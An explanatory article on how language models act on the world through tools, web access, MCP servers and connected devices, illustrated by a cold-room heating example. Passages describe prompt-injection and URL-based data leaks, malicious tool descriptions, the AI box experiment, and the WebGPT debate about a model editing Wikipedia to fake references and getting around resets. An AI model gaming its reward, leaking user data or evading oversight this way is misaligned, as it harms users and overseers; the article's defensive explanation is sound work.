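# How internet access, tools and machines let AI systems affect the physical world

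## How a program that outputs text can affect the world

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Someone can run such a model on a laptop with no network connection and type in a question. The program turns the words into numbers, computes a continuation and displays it. If nobody reads the answer, the only effects are that the processor warms a little and the screen changes.

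As of late 2026, people use language models to send messages, fill in web forms, and operate microscopes and robot arms. The models still produce text, but people have connected them to software and equipment that act on it. A model's effect on the physical world therefore depends on these connections as well as its capability. For example, a less capable model with access to a building's heating can affect a room more than a very capable model with no connected tools.

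### What has to be added

A *tool* is a function outside the model, such as a search engine or a motor command, that the model's output can trigger. The model triggers it by outputting a *tool call*, a structured piece of text that names the tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, picks out the call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. A tool call has no effect without a harness. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own."

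The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness. In this account, the harness also assembles the model's prompts, tracks the state of the task, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each step.

A harness on an isolated computer can write files and run calculations there. It needs a network connection to reach anything further away, and an actuator or a person to move or heat something. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *actuator* as "a device for moving or controlling a mechanism or system", one that turns electric current or fluid pressure into motion. A second NIST definition, for networked devices, is broader and includes any part that can change something in the physical world, so an electric heater counts even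 though it has no moving parts. A *sensor* works in the other direction, and NIST defines it as something that measures a physical quantity and converts it into a signal.

Sensors and actuators also appear in the classic definition of an *agent*, from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*: anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This includes software, which acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending network packets. The chapter notes that even a pocket calculator would fit this broad definition, though calling it an agent would explain nothing. For language models, a narrower definition is more useful, in which an agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that each step depends on the result of the last.

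A *channel* is any route by which a model's output can change something outside the computer it runs on. Some changes are digital (changes in data), such as a delivered message or an order in a shop's database. Others are physical, such as a warmer room or a cut piece of steel. A digital change often leads to a physical one, as when warehouse staff send out a parcel because of an order in the database. The staff are *human intermediaries*, people who carry out what an AI system asked for, advised or paid for. An action is direct when machines alone carry it from the model's output to the physical change.

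### One request, four set-ups

Suppose someone in a cold room with a hot-water radiator types a request to make the room warmer.

In the simplest set-up, the model has no tools and can only give advice. It outputs a suggestion to open the radiator valve and close the window. The user reads this, finds it sensible and turns the valve, doing the job of an actuator. The user also serves as the sensor, by feeling any change in temperature. The model gets no information about the result unless the user types it in.

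If the harness has a messaging tool, the model can output a tool call containing the caretaker's address and a sentence about the cold room, and the harness sends the message. The model gets back a notice that the message has arrived. An agent would be wrong to treat this notice as success, because the room is still cold. The caretaker may read the message an hour later, question it, or turn up the boiler for the whole building. The person who does the work is no longer the person who made the request, and may know nothing about the conversation that led to it.

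A networked thermostat lets the model change the heating without a caretaker. It matches NIST's *IoT device* entry (IoT stands for "internet of things"), which describes a device with at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface. The harness might offer two tools for it. A *perception tool*, which only reads data, gets the temperature. An *action tool*, which changes something outside the model, sets it. The model outputs a call to the action tool with the value 21 degrees, and the harness passes it on. The thermostat then compares its own reading with 21 and switches the heating on and off. The language model supplies one number, and the thermostat, a much older kind of machine, does the physical control. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by Poole and Mackworth, uses a thermostat as an example of a very simple agent in its section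 *Agents Situated in Environments*. Someone still had to fit the thermostat, wire it to the boiler and give the harness access beforehand.

If the valve only turns by hand, a robot could turn it. A language model might output an instruction to grip and turn the valve, which other software converts into movements, or a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, could output the movements itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, illustrates the difficulty of physical tasks with a system that can correctly explain how to pick up a glass but can't estimate its weight, hold it steadily or notice that it has begun to slip. With a stiff valve, the robot has to correct its grip as it turns, and too much force may break the stem. The user in the advice set-up made these adjustments without noticing.

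### What "physical AI" includes

The term *physical AI* has no settled definition. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of such systems, define it as AI that acts directly in the physical world. They include intelligent devices with at least one actuator and some autonomy, and exclude AI systems that act through human intermediaries. By this definition, the robot at the radiator is physical AI, but the advice and the message to the caretaker are not. The thermostat is a borderline case because it has an actuator but the language model runs somewhere else. Whether it counts depends on whether one treats the model, the harness and the thermostat as a single system.

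*Physical AI* takes the broader view on that point. A system needs a path for intervention, "whether through direct actuation or commands to controlled equipment", and its parts can be far apart. The monograph's examples include a traffic-management system with detectors and signal controllers all over a city, and a learned controller for the magnets that shape the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The security technologist Bruce Schneier has described much the same thing as a new sort of robot, with its sensors and actuators spread through the environment and its processing elsewhere. But the monograph also requires feedback, meaning that what happens in the world has to influence what the system does next. A model that switches on an electric heater once does not meet this requirement if nothing in the system ever checks the temperature, even though the room gets warmer.

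Excluding people makes sense for research on robot safety. Alt and colleagues are concerned with problems that come with machine bodies, such as malicious text on a poster in view of a robot's camera, control loops that leave little time for monitoring, and fleets of robots that someone may have to visit to shut down. None of these problems arises with a caretaker. But as an account of how AI affects the physical world, the definition leaves out every user who follows a chatbot's instructions and every worker who fills an order that an agent placed. These routes need no new hardware. Alt and colleagues acknowledge them, writing that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

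Textbooks have long treated a person as a possible part of an agent. Poole and Mackworth give the example of an advice-giving computer coupled with a human who supplies the observations and carries out the task. The 2023 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls an agent with a human in the loop *semi-autonomous*. On this view, the user and the model in the first set-up form one agent. It is a little odd to call someone turning on a radiator a component, and the user, unlike a motor, can decline. Still, an analysis of physical effects has to include this case, and the word "channel" covers all four set-ups while leaving open who or what the agent is.

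### Five questions to ask of any channel

All four set-ups can have the same result, a warm room. We can tell them apart by asking five questions, which also apply to a web search or a milling machine.

| | Advice to the user | Message to a caretaker | Networked thermostat | Robot at the valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model emit? | Prose | A tool call containing a message | A tool call containing a number | An instruction, or movements |
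| What executes it? | The user | The harness, then the caretaker | The harness, then the thermostat | The harness and the robot's motor controllers |
| Who else must act? | The user | The caretaker | Nobody at the time | Nobody at the time |
| How quickly does the result come back? | When the user reports it, if ever | Delivery notice at once; news of the heating when the caretaker replies | Confirmation at once; the temperature as the room warms | Continuously during the movement; the temperature later |
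| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by closing the valve | The heating, yes; a message already read, no | Yes, with a new setting | Yes, unless the valve breaks |

The form of the output determines what software can check. A harness can refuse any thermostat setting above 25 degrees with one line of code. No comparably simple rule will catch bad advice in a paragraph of prose, so readers have to judge it themselves.

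The model only outputs text, so what it can do in practice depends largely on the software or people that carry out its requests. A harness with no messaging tool cannot write to the caretaker, however often the model outputs the request. A person who receives a request can refuse it, misunderstand it or improve on it, as when the caretaker finds that the radiator only needs bleeding. An entry of "nobody at the time" means that no person can make such a correction at the moment of action, though people still installed the equipment and granted access to it.

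How fast the result has to come back depends on the process. *Physical AI* points out that a correct estimate may be useless for control if it comes too late. A robot's grip needs correction within a fraction of a second, whereas a radiator can be adjusted more slowly. Slow feedback can also mislead an agent. If it raises the thermostat to 21 °C, reads 17 °C a minute later and raises the setting again, it will overheat the room because it has mistaken a delay for a failure.

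Actions also differ in whether they can be reversed. The monograph contrasts a simulation, which can restart from a saved state, with a spilled chemical, a damaged component or a contaminated sample, which may be costly or impossible to restore. It concludes that physical systems generally lack an exact and inexpensive reset. Alt and colleagues regard direct interaction with the environment, and its often irreversible consequences, as the most dangerous property of physical AI. They include delayed and indirect harm, as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler. But whether a particular action is physical or digital is a poor guide to whether it can be reversed, since a thermostat can be turned back down, while a message can't be taken back once the caretaker has read it.

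### From the AI box to connected products

Early writers on AI safety often discussed the opposite arrangement, the *AI box*, in which an AI runs in isolation on sealed hardware, with a single channel for communicating with its operators. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky twice played such an AI in a private chat to test whether talk alone could persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". A 2012 paper, *Thinking inside the box*, examined the closely related *oracle AI*, which acts in the world only by answering questions. It therefore has the same channel as the model that advised the user about the valve.

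Since 2021, AI companies have connected language models to the web, to other software and, more recently, to physical equipment. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a research model that could search the web and read pages. In March 2023 plugins connected ChatGPT to outside services. Schneier predicted that in 2024 people would start connecting language models to sensors and actuators, and gave an AI-driven thermostat as one example. Anthropic released Computer Use in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. Van Duijn and colleagues describe both products as wrapping ordinary desktop and browser actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, into tools that a model can call. In November 2024 Anthropic also published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools so that any model can call them. On 27 August 2026, as Forlini (2026)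 reported in *Fortune*, Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate laboratory and factory equipment. Anthropic's announcement gives "get temperature" and "set temperature" as sample commands.

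## Search access: when reading the web changes something

A model with only a search tool can still act on the world, even though reading a web page looks as harmless as the "get temperature" command in Anthropic's hardware standard, which leaves the room as it was. To read a page, a program first has to send a message to someone else's computer, and the owner of that computer determines what happens when the message arrives.

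### What a web request does

Suppose the model in the cold-room example has a tool for opening web pages, and outputs a call to open a page about bleeding radiators. The harness takes the page's address, or URL, from the call. The address names a site and a page on it, and may end with extra details such as search terms. The harness finds the computer that hosts the site (the *server*) and sends it a short message containing the address and a *method*, a word for the kind of request. A program on the server prepares a response and sends it back, and the harness passes the page's text to the model.

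The two most familiar methods are GET and POST. MDN's *HTTP request methods*, part of a reference site for web developers, defines GET as a request that should only retrieve data. POST submits something to the server and often changes what the server stores. A browser normally sends a GET when someone follows a link and a POST when someone places an order. W3C's *URIs, Addressability, and the use of HTTP GET and POST* (2004), guidance from the web's main standards body, compares GET to a question and POST to an order, so under this convention nobody takes on an obligation by following a link.

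Even a proper GET has some effects. The server may record it in a log or add one to a visitor counter. An earlier version of the HTTP standard, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, gives the example of a click on an advertisement that charges the advertiser's account. Web engineers still call GET "safe" because the visitor has not asked for any change, though the server may make some anyway, as MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains.

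Nothing in the network enforces the convention. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, notes that an address may look like a file name even though the server runs a program each time it receives a request for it. Whoever writes that program has to make sure that a GET changes nothing important, and some programmers don't. W3C describes a mailing list that emails new subscribers a link and confirms the subscription as soon as anyone opens it. An email program that loads links in advance would then subscribe people without their knowledge. W3C blames the site, since the email program did only what the standard allows.

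Software that follows links automatically can delete data. In a 2002 exchange among software developers (continued in Warsaw, 2002, *Off topic*), Chuq Von Rospach described a search indexer that followed every link it found, including the "delete this database" links in an administration tool, and wiped out the database that held the system's own accounts. Three years later, Google released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded links before the user clicked on them. According to Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, it did this even inside password-protected applications, which could amount to clicking every "delete this" link on the page. It also bypassed the confirmation warnings.

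Both programs only fetched pages. A language model that only follows links could accidentally delete records in the same way. This is less likely if it browses without logging in, because sites usually show "delete" links only to logged-in users.

### What an address gives away

A request also sends information out. If the user in the cold room mentions an illness and the model searches for "effects of cold rooms on" that illness, the search company receives the name of the illness. Fielding and colleagues warn that when software builds an address from what a user typed, the address can contain sensitive data. W3C gives the example of a bank whose page addresses contain the customer's account number, which may end up in an advertiser's logs if the customer clicks through to the advertiser's site. The bank therefore offers a secure connection, so that the browser does not reveal the address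 to the next site.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to get a language model to leak private data by requesting a web address that contains it. The attacker can then read the data in the logs of their own site. The user may not notice, since the request can happen in the background, for instance when the system loads an image. "Read-only" access can therefore still expose the user's data, even though it leaves the site's data unchanged.

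### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) explains OpenAI's reasoning about the risk of giving its research model WebGPT live web access. OpenAI adapted three sizes of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its progress so far, and had to output one command. It could search Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage for later use as a reference. Two other commands ended the session, one with an answer and one without. The software ignored any other output, so the model had no command for filling in a form.

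GPT-3 hadn't learned the format of these commands, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the people who made the recordings 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the forum Reddit 69% of the time.

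Section 6.5 of the WebGPT paper discusses the risks of live web access, which the model had during both training and use. The researchers were worried about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The judges rewarded well-supported answers. If the model had been able to use forms, the researchers wrote, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If it had stumbled on this trick, reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened it, even if no human demonstrator had ever done it.

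Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from such side effects to be very low, because the model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. They acknowledged that a sufficiently capable system might find a way to do more with this access, but thought WebGPT was far from capable enough. Because more capable models could pose much more serious risks, they wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof of safety before connecting such models to the web, even during training. They suggested using tripwire tests to detect at an early stage when a model is exploiting its access.

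The wiped database shows that limiting the model to existing links is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The model's limited ability was the better reason for calling the risk low, but that reason will stop holding as models become more capable, which is why the researchers wanted the burden of proof to rise.

### Does read-only access count as isolation?

The project set off a dispute on AI safety research forums over whether such work lets AI "out of the box". Jacob Hilton, one of the four researchers who led the project, had anticipated this objection in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post on the motivation for WebGPT. Hilton took the concern seriously but considered the case for it weak. He argued that models need less access to cause harm as they improve, so only heavy restrictions would make research meaningfully safer, and these would hinder it. Experiments with weak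 models, he added, reveal problems while little is at stake. But he thought that training models on tasks that require real-world side effects called for careful thought beforehand.

The main critic agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the web was not dangerous in itself, but objected to where the research was heading. Reinforcement learning on the live internet rewards a model for acting independently where many of its actions have permanent effects and people struggle to supervise it. The critic also rejected the claim that only heavy restrictions help, since even mild ones make it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people. Some plans for controlling untrustworthy AI systems involve resetting them often and denying them long-term memory, and a model that can store things on the internet could get around both.

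A researcher who had advised the WebGPT team replied that withholding web access makes a model much less useful and only slightly safer. The researcher argued that the danger comes mainly from how intelligent a model is, so a less intelligent model with more access is better than a more intelligent one in isolation. In this view, a model able to do serious harm with web access could probably do so without it, because a developer that relies on AI for its own research gives the model far better opportunities to do harm inside the company. The researcher conceded that publishing WebGPT might speed up work on such systems, and could imagine this making publication harmful on balance.

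Much of this depends on whether there will be a period when models can do serious damage through the web but can't break out of isolation. If that period is long, keeping models offline is valuable even though it eventually fails. A participant in a related discussion compared this to chess, where a strong program can beat an amateur without its queen but may lose if it also gives up its rooks. Hilton didn't find the argument from such a period persuasive. The critic thought most practical plans for AI safety already assumed one.

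Another participant observed that many sites take actions in response to a GET request, including deleting files and banning users. A model with read-only access also chooses the queries and addresses it sends out, so it is not isolated, though it has far fewer ways to act than a model that can submit forms.

### Search and browsing in 2026

In current products, search is often one tool and opening a page is another. Anthropic's documentation for Claude's page-opening tool, *Web fetch tool*, describes the usual sequence, in which Claude runs a search, picks a promising result, fetches the full text and answers with citations. The tool sometimes returns a stored copy of a page. Developers can cap the number of fetches or restrict them to named sites. Browsing agents can also type text and submit forms, according to *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025).

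Anthropic does not let Claude make up addresses for the fetch tool. Until July 2026, an address had to come from the user, a search result or a page Claude had already fetched. Allowing links from fetched pages is similar to WebGPT's limit to existing links, but it let private information leak. Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had built a site that could work out private details from the links Claude followed on it. Each choice between links conveys a little information, and a series of choices can spell out a word. In tests, the site obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

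OpenAI instead lets ChatGPT load an address automatically only if it is already in a separate index of the public web, built without access to any user's conversations. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, the system tells the model to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites too weak a check, partly because a trusted site may redirect visitors to another site.

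These rules are stricter than WebGPT's, so precautions have grown along with capability. But Nakano and colleagues also asked for a burden of proof, which would require the developer to show that access is safe before granting it. Anthropic's documentation instead warns of "residual risk" and advises developers to consider switching the tool off if leaks are a concern. OpenAI claims one specific protection, against quiet leaks through the web address itself, and says this doesn't make browsing safe in every sense. Both companies' rules guard against outsiders who manipulate a model in a finished product, whereas the 2021 warning was about a model that discovers a harmful shortcut by itself, possibly during training. A rule about links in a consumer product does little to address that risk.

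### How reading steers a model

A model also takes in information from the web, and what it reads can change what it does next, even without an attacker. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. In one failure, it relied on a poor source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues noted that citations make such answers look more authoritative, so people may rely on them too much. If a page gives bad advice about boilers, a search-only model can pass it on to a user who then follows it.

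*Prompt injection* is a deliberate attack in which someone places text in material that a model will read, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attack is possible because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text in the same input. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions to a Wikipedia article. People could influence models this way by 2023, whereas the worry in 2021 had been that a model would edit Wikipedia to influence people.

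Models have since become better at ignoring crude instructions, and attackers have turned to con artists' methods. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, that used a misleading email and worked 50% of the time in testing. That figure applies only to this attack, combined with a user request that told ChatGPT to read the day's emails and check every source. OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but gives no rate for these.

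OpenAI says that filtering out malicious text becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company therefore also tries to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. It compares the model to a customer service worker who will inevitably be deceived by some callers, so software caps the refunds a customer can receive. Similarly, ChatGPT is designed to block a suspicious transmission or ask the user to confirm it.

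The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what else the model is connected to. If the model has a search tool but no private data, a successful attack can distort its answer or send it to the wrong page. If it also has the user's emails, the attack can leak them through a web address the model opens. And if the harness includes the action tool for the thermostat, text on a web page could make the model turn off the heating.

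## Tool calls: how a model's text becomes an action

Text on a web page can turn off the heating only if the model outputs a tool call and the harness runs it. Every action an agent takes through software depends on the same two steps.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose the caretaker finds a broken radiator valve and asks an agent to order a new one. The building's supplier takes orders online, and a developer has written a function, `order_part`, that places them.

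The model needs a description of the function before it can use it. Along with the caretaker's request, the harness therefore puts three things into the model's input: the function's name, a sentence explaining what it does, and a *schema*, which lists the inputs it accepts. Here the schema asks for a part number, a delivery address and a quantity, which has to be a whole number from 1 to 5. The model then outputs text as usual, but this time the text is a tool call:

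```json
{
  "name": "order_part",
  "input": {
    "part_number": "RV-15",
    "quantity": 1,
    "deliver_to": "Boiler room, 4 Mill Lane"
  }
}
```

Nothing has happened at the supplier yet. Anthropic's interface labels a response like this as a tool request so the developer's code can tell it apart from an ordinary answer. The harness checks the tool's name and inputs against the schema, and rejects the call if the quantity is 500 or the address is missing. The developer may have added other checks, such as a spending limit or a message asking the caretaker to confirm.

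If the call passes, the harness sends the order to the supplier, using a password that need not be in the model's input. The supplier's computer returns an order number and a delivery date. The harness adds these to the model's input, and the model outputs a sentence telling the caretaker when the valve will arrive. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the same sequence, in which the code runs "on the application side". The model produces only two pieces of text, the call and the message to the caretaker. The harness places the order, and the supplier's staff and a delivery driver get the valve to the caretaker.

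A schema is good at catching calls with the wrong form. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, gives the example of a bank-transfer tool that accepts the details for either an internal transfer or a wire transfer. A call that mixes the two fails before any money moves. OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which makes the model produce inputs that fit the schema. But no schema can detect that RV-15 is the wrong size for this radiator, so the call would pass every check and the wrong valve would arrive.

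### MCP and who approves a call

Without a common standard, developers have to write five separate connections to link five AI applications to the supplier. Under the Model Context Protocol, the supplier writes a single *server*, a program that lists its functions in a standard format and runs them on request. The AI application, called the *host*, contains a small component called a *client* for each server it connects to. The client fetches the server's list of tools, and the host puts each tool's name, description and schema into the model's input.

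Anyone can publish a server. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports more than ten thousand public servers and notes that those from companies such as Slack and those from individuals can differ greatly in quality. Tool descriptions go into the model's input, so a malicious one could work as a prompt injection. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, hosts are therefore to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server. A server may also change its list of tools while running, so a developer who has reviewed the list once can't assume it will stay the same.

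The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), recommended, but did not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Many developers haven't followed this recommendation. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 90.8% kept some record of tool calls, but only 37.2% held a call back until someone approved it. For example, ChatMCP shows a box that the user has to answer before the tool runs, while NextChat logs the call and runs it immediately.

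Skipping approval is also less work for the developer. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made harness that runs each tool as soon as Claude calls it. Developers who want a person to approve calls have to write the approval step themselves.

### Functions, code and the screen

A dedicated function like `order_part` gives the agent access to one service, and only to the operations its author wrote. If the supplier offers no function for cancelling an order, the agent can't cancel one this way. Most tools on MCP servers are dedicated functions.

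In *code execution*, the model outputs a program and the harness runs it. The program can do anything that the computer's permissions and network connection allow. On a computer with no network connection, it may be able to do little more than run calculations and change files. With a network connection and the right passwords, it can place an order, adjust a thermostat or send a thousand emails. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes how the program can also call dedicated functions, so a single output can lead to many actions.

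In *computer use*, the harness gives the model a screenshot. The model outputs an instruction such as "click at 640, 410" or some text to type, and the harness carries it out and returns a new screenshot. This gives the model access to any program or website that a person could operate from the same screen. A supplier doesn't need to build anything for AI, because the agent can use its customer order form.

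These last two interfaces make the set of possible actions open-ended. A developer can tell what an agent can do from a list of five functions, but no one can list every program a model might write. On a screen, the basic operations may be few, such as clicking and typing, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. A harness can easily cap the quantity in `order_part`, but to determine whether a click at coordinates 640, 410 lands on "Buy" or "Cancel", it would also have to interpret the screen. The remaining limits are outside the tool, such as which accounts are logged in and which parts of the network the computer can reach.

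The three interfaces often overlap. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gives the example of an agent that works on code stored on GitHub. The agent can open the website in a browser, type commands in a terminal or call functions on GitHub's MCP server. Microsoft warns that permissions and changes in one may not carry over to the others. For example, permission to use the MCP server does not log the agent in on the website, and switching to another version of the code in the browser leaves the terminal on the old one. The overlap also means that taking away `order_part` won't stop an agent from ordering valves if it still has a browser logged in to the supplier's website.

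### From ChatGPT plugins to agents

Researchers were connecting models to tools before the public could use them. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into three stages. At first, developers explained the tools in the prompt and relied on the model to follow the instructions. ReAct, the best-known method of this kind, had the model alternate between reasoning, acting and reading the result. This was slow and often failed on long tasks, so from 2023 researchers trained models on examples of correct tool calls. Since 2024 they have increasingly used reinforcement learning, partly because fixed examples taught models too little about recovering from errors.

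OpenAI brought tools to its consumer chatbot, ChatGPT, on 23 March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that a language model by itself can only "emit text", and that another process is needed to follow any instructions in the text. Plugins supplied that process. Companies described their services in a standard file, and the model could call the services once the descriptions were in its prompt. The first partners included Expedia for travel, OpenTable for restaurants and Instacart for groceries, so a plugin could already lead to someone delivering food.

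In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that connecting models to external tools "introduces new opportunities as well as significant new risks". Connected models could give users up-to-date information and answers they could check against a source, but they could also take harmful or unintended actions and help people defraud others. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. The company started with a small group of users and restricted its own two plugins. The browser could only make GET requests, so it could not submit forms, and the code interpreter had no internet access.

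Both restrictions had loosened by July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a version of ChatGPT that combined all three interfaces. It had its own virtual computer, on which it could operate websites by sight, type commands in a terminal with limited network access, and call other companies' services directly. Much of the protection now depended on the model and the user rather than the tools. OpenAI trained the model to ask before it bought anything and to refuse bank transfers, and required the user to watch while it sent emails. The company acknowledged that the agent carried more overall risk than its earlier products.

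OpenAI has since marked both announcements as outdated. In 2026 the large AI companies all support MCP, and users of some agents can decide how much to approve. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, has a settings file that allows or blocks particular tools, and a mode that skips permission checks. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 lets a tool pause partway through a call to request a missing detail or a confirmation. *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, a newsletter from the company TinyFish, calls this the protocol's first built-in way to stop mid-action.

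### What 177,436 tools show

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives detailed evidence on what such tools do. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, collected 73,338 candidate MCP servers from GitHub and Smithery, an online directory. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that the rest were working servers and not just documentation. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

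Claude also sorted the tools into three classes: perception tools, such as a search for concert tickets; reasoning tools, which plan or analyse, such as a calculator; and action tools, for tasks ranging from editing a file to steering a drone. Fourteen people each classified 100 tools without seeing Claude's answers, and their answers matched Claude's 81% of the time.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools. To estimate use, Stein counted downloads from the two main libraries of JavaScript and Python packages, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of these downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though they made up only 36% of the tools published. Stein attributes the rise mainly to tools for operating browsers and computers, the most open-ended kind.

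The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post on the same study, gives the starting share as 24%, with the same end point of 65%. Neither text explains the difference, but they probably rest on different runs of the analysis, because other numbers also differ slightly. For example, the share of servers with signs of AI-assisted coding is 28% in the paper and 29% in the blog post. The starting share is also the easiest to shift, because there were so few downloads at the time. Even in January 2025 there were only about 80,000, compared with 14 million in February 2026. On either figure, the share of action tools more than doubled.

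The study measures use by downloads, but a download shows only that someone installed a server, not that an agent ever called it. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Microsoft found 29 tools on Playwright, a popular server for operating a browser, so a single installation would count as 29 uses even if the agent only ever looked at one page. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the downloads from the JavaScript library, so the trend depends heavily on how Claude classified them.

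Few of the tools seem to move anything physical. Stein's classification includes a category for "physical extensions", such as robot arms, laboratory tools and mobile robots, and the paper mentions drone navigation among the small number of high-stakes tools. It assigns 664 tools on 59 servers to industrial and agricultural work, less than 0.4% of the total, and another 199 to energy and power systems. The counts are by subject, so they include tools that only read a factory's data and may miss a robot arm that Claude classified under research. Still, they show that few public tools are meant for factories, farms and power plants. Such equipment also needs drivers, which are software that translates general commands for a particular device.

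These counts also leave out indirect physical effects. When an agent orders a radiator valve through a browser, the study counts the browser as a general-purpose software tool, even though the order leads to a physical delivery. Stein notes that the method can't track what agents do with general-purpose tools. As these tools become more popular, a list of published tools reveals less about agents' actions.

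Public repositories also leave out private tools. A factory has little reason to publish the server that controls its machines, so physical tools may be especially underrepresented. The downloads don't include the connectors built into ChatGPT or Claude either. Stein regards the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

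A newer and larger count has the same limitation. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) found 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers in seven public directories in May 2026. Cohere, an AI company, used more directories than Stein, so the difference between the two totals is not all growth. Cohere checked whether each tool could carry out a whole task from the US government's database of occupations, rather than just inform a person or handle one step. Only 2.6% could, and 419 of 923 occupations had no such tool. Cohere concluded that specialised work is hard to automate where it is physical or involves dealing with people, and easier where people already do it through software.

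### Reliability over many steps

If most tools handle a single step, an agent has to call many of them to finish a job. To replace every faulty valve in a large building, it might have to read inspection reports, look up part numbers, compare prices, place orders and book a plumber for each flat. Even if errors are rare at each step, the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would therefore complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% would increase that success rate to about 95%.

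Checking has a similar effect without a better model. Suppose that the harness checks each result, catches a fraction *c* of the failures, and has the agent try those steps once more with the same chance of success. A step then succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*. The first term is success at the first attempt, and the second is a failure that the harness catches and the agent puts right. With *p* at 99%, the chance of completing the whole task without an error is:

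| Failures caught and retried | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| Half | 95.1% | 77.6% | 60.3% |
| Nine in ten | 98.9% | 94.7% | 89.7% |
| All | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Retrying each failed step once makes a 100-step task almost certain to succeed if the harness detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the task still fails about 40% of the time. An agent's success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether it can detect that a step has failed.

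Tools often make this difficult. MCP has a flag that servers can use to mark a result as an error, so that the model can correct its inputs and try again. When Microsoft tested 1,470 servers, 5,983 results came back without the flag, and the language model GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them described errors. Some messages wouldn't help even a careful reader. One search tool returned "error: job", and another told the user to retry "with 0 or fewer IDs". The test probably exaggerates the problem, since many servers need a login that Microsoft's software didn't have. A harness that relies only on the flag would treat all of these failures as successes, but a model that reads the text has a better chance of noticing them, as GPT-4.1 did.

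The assumption that steps are independent is also a simplification. If an agent misreads the valve size in the inspection report, it will probably order the wrong part again on the second attempt. Its notes will contain the same error, so the order has to be checked against other information, such as a photograph of the old valve. Correlated errors like these make retrying less useful than the table suggests. On the other hand, the formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, while in practice an agent may notice at step 30 that step 12 went wrong and go back to fix it.

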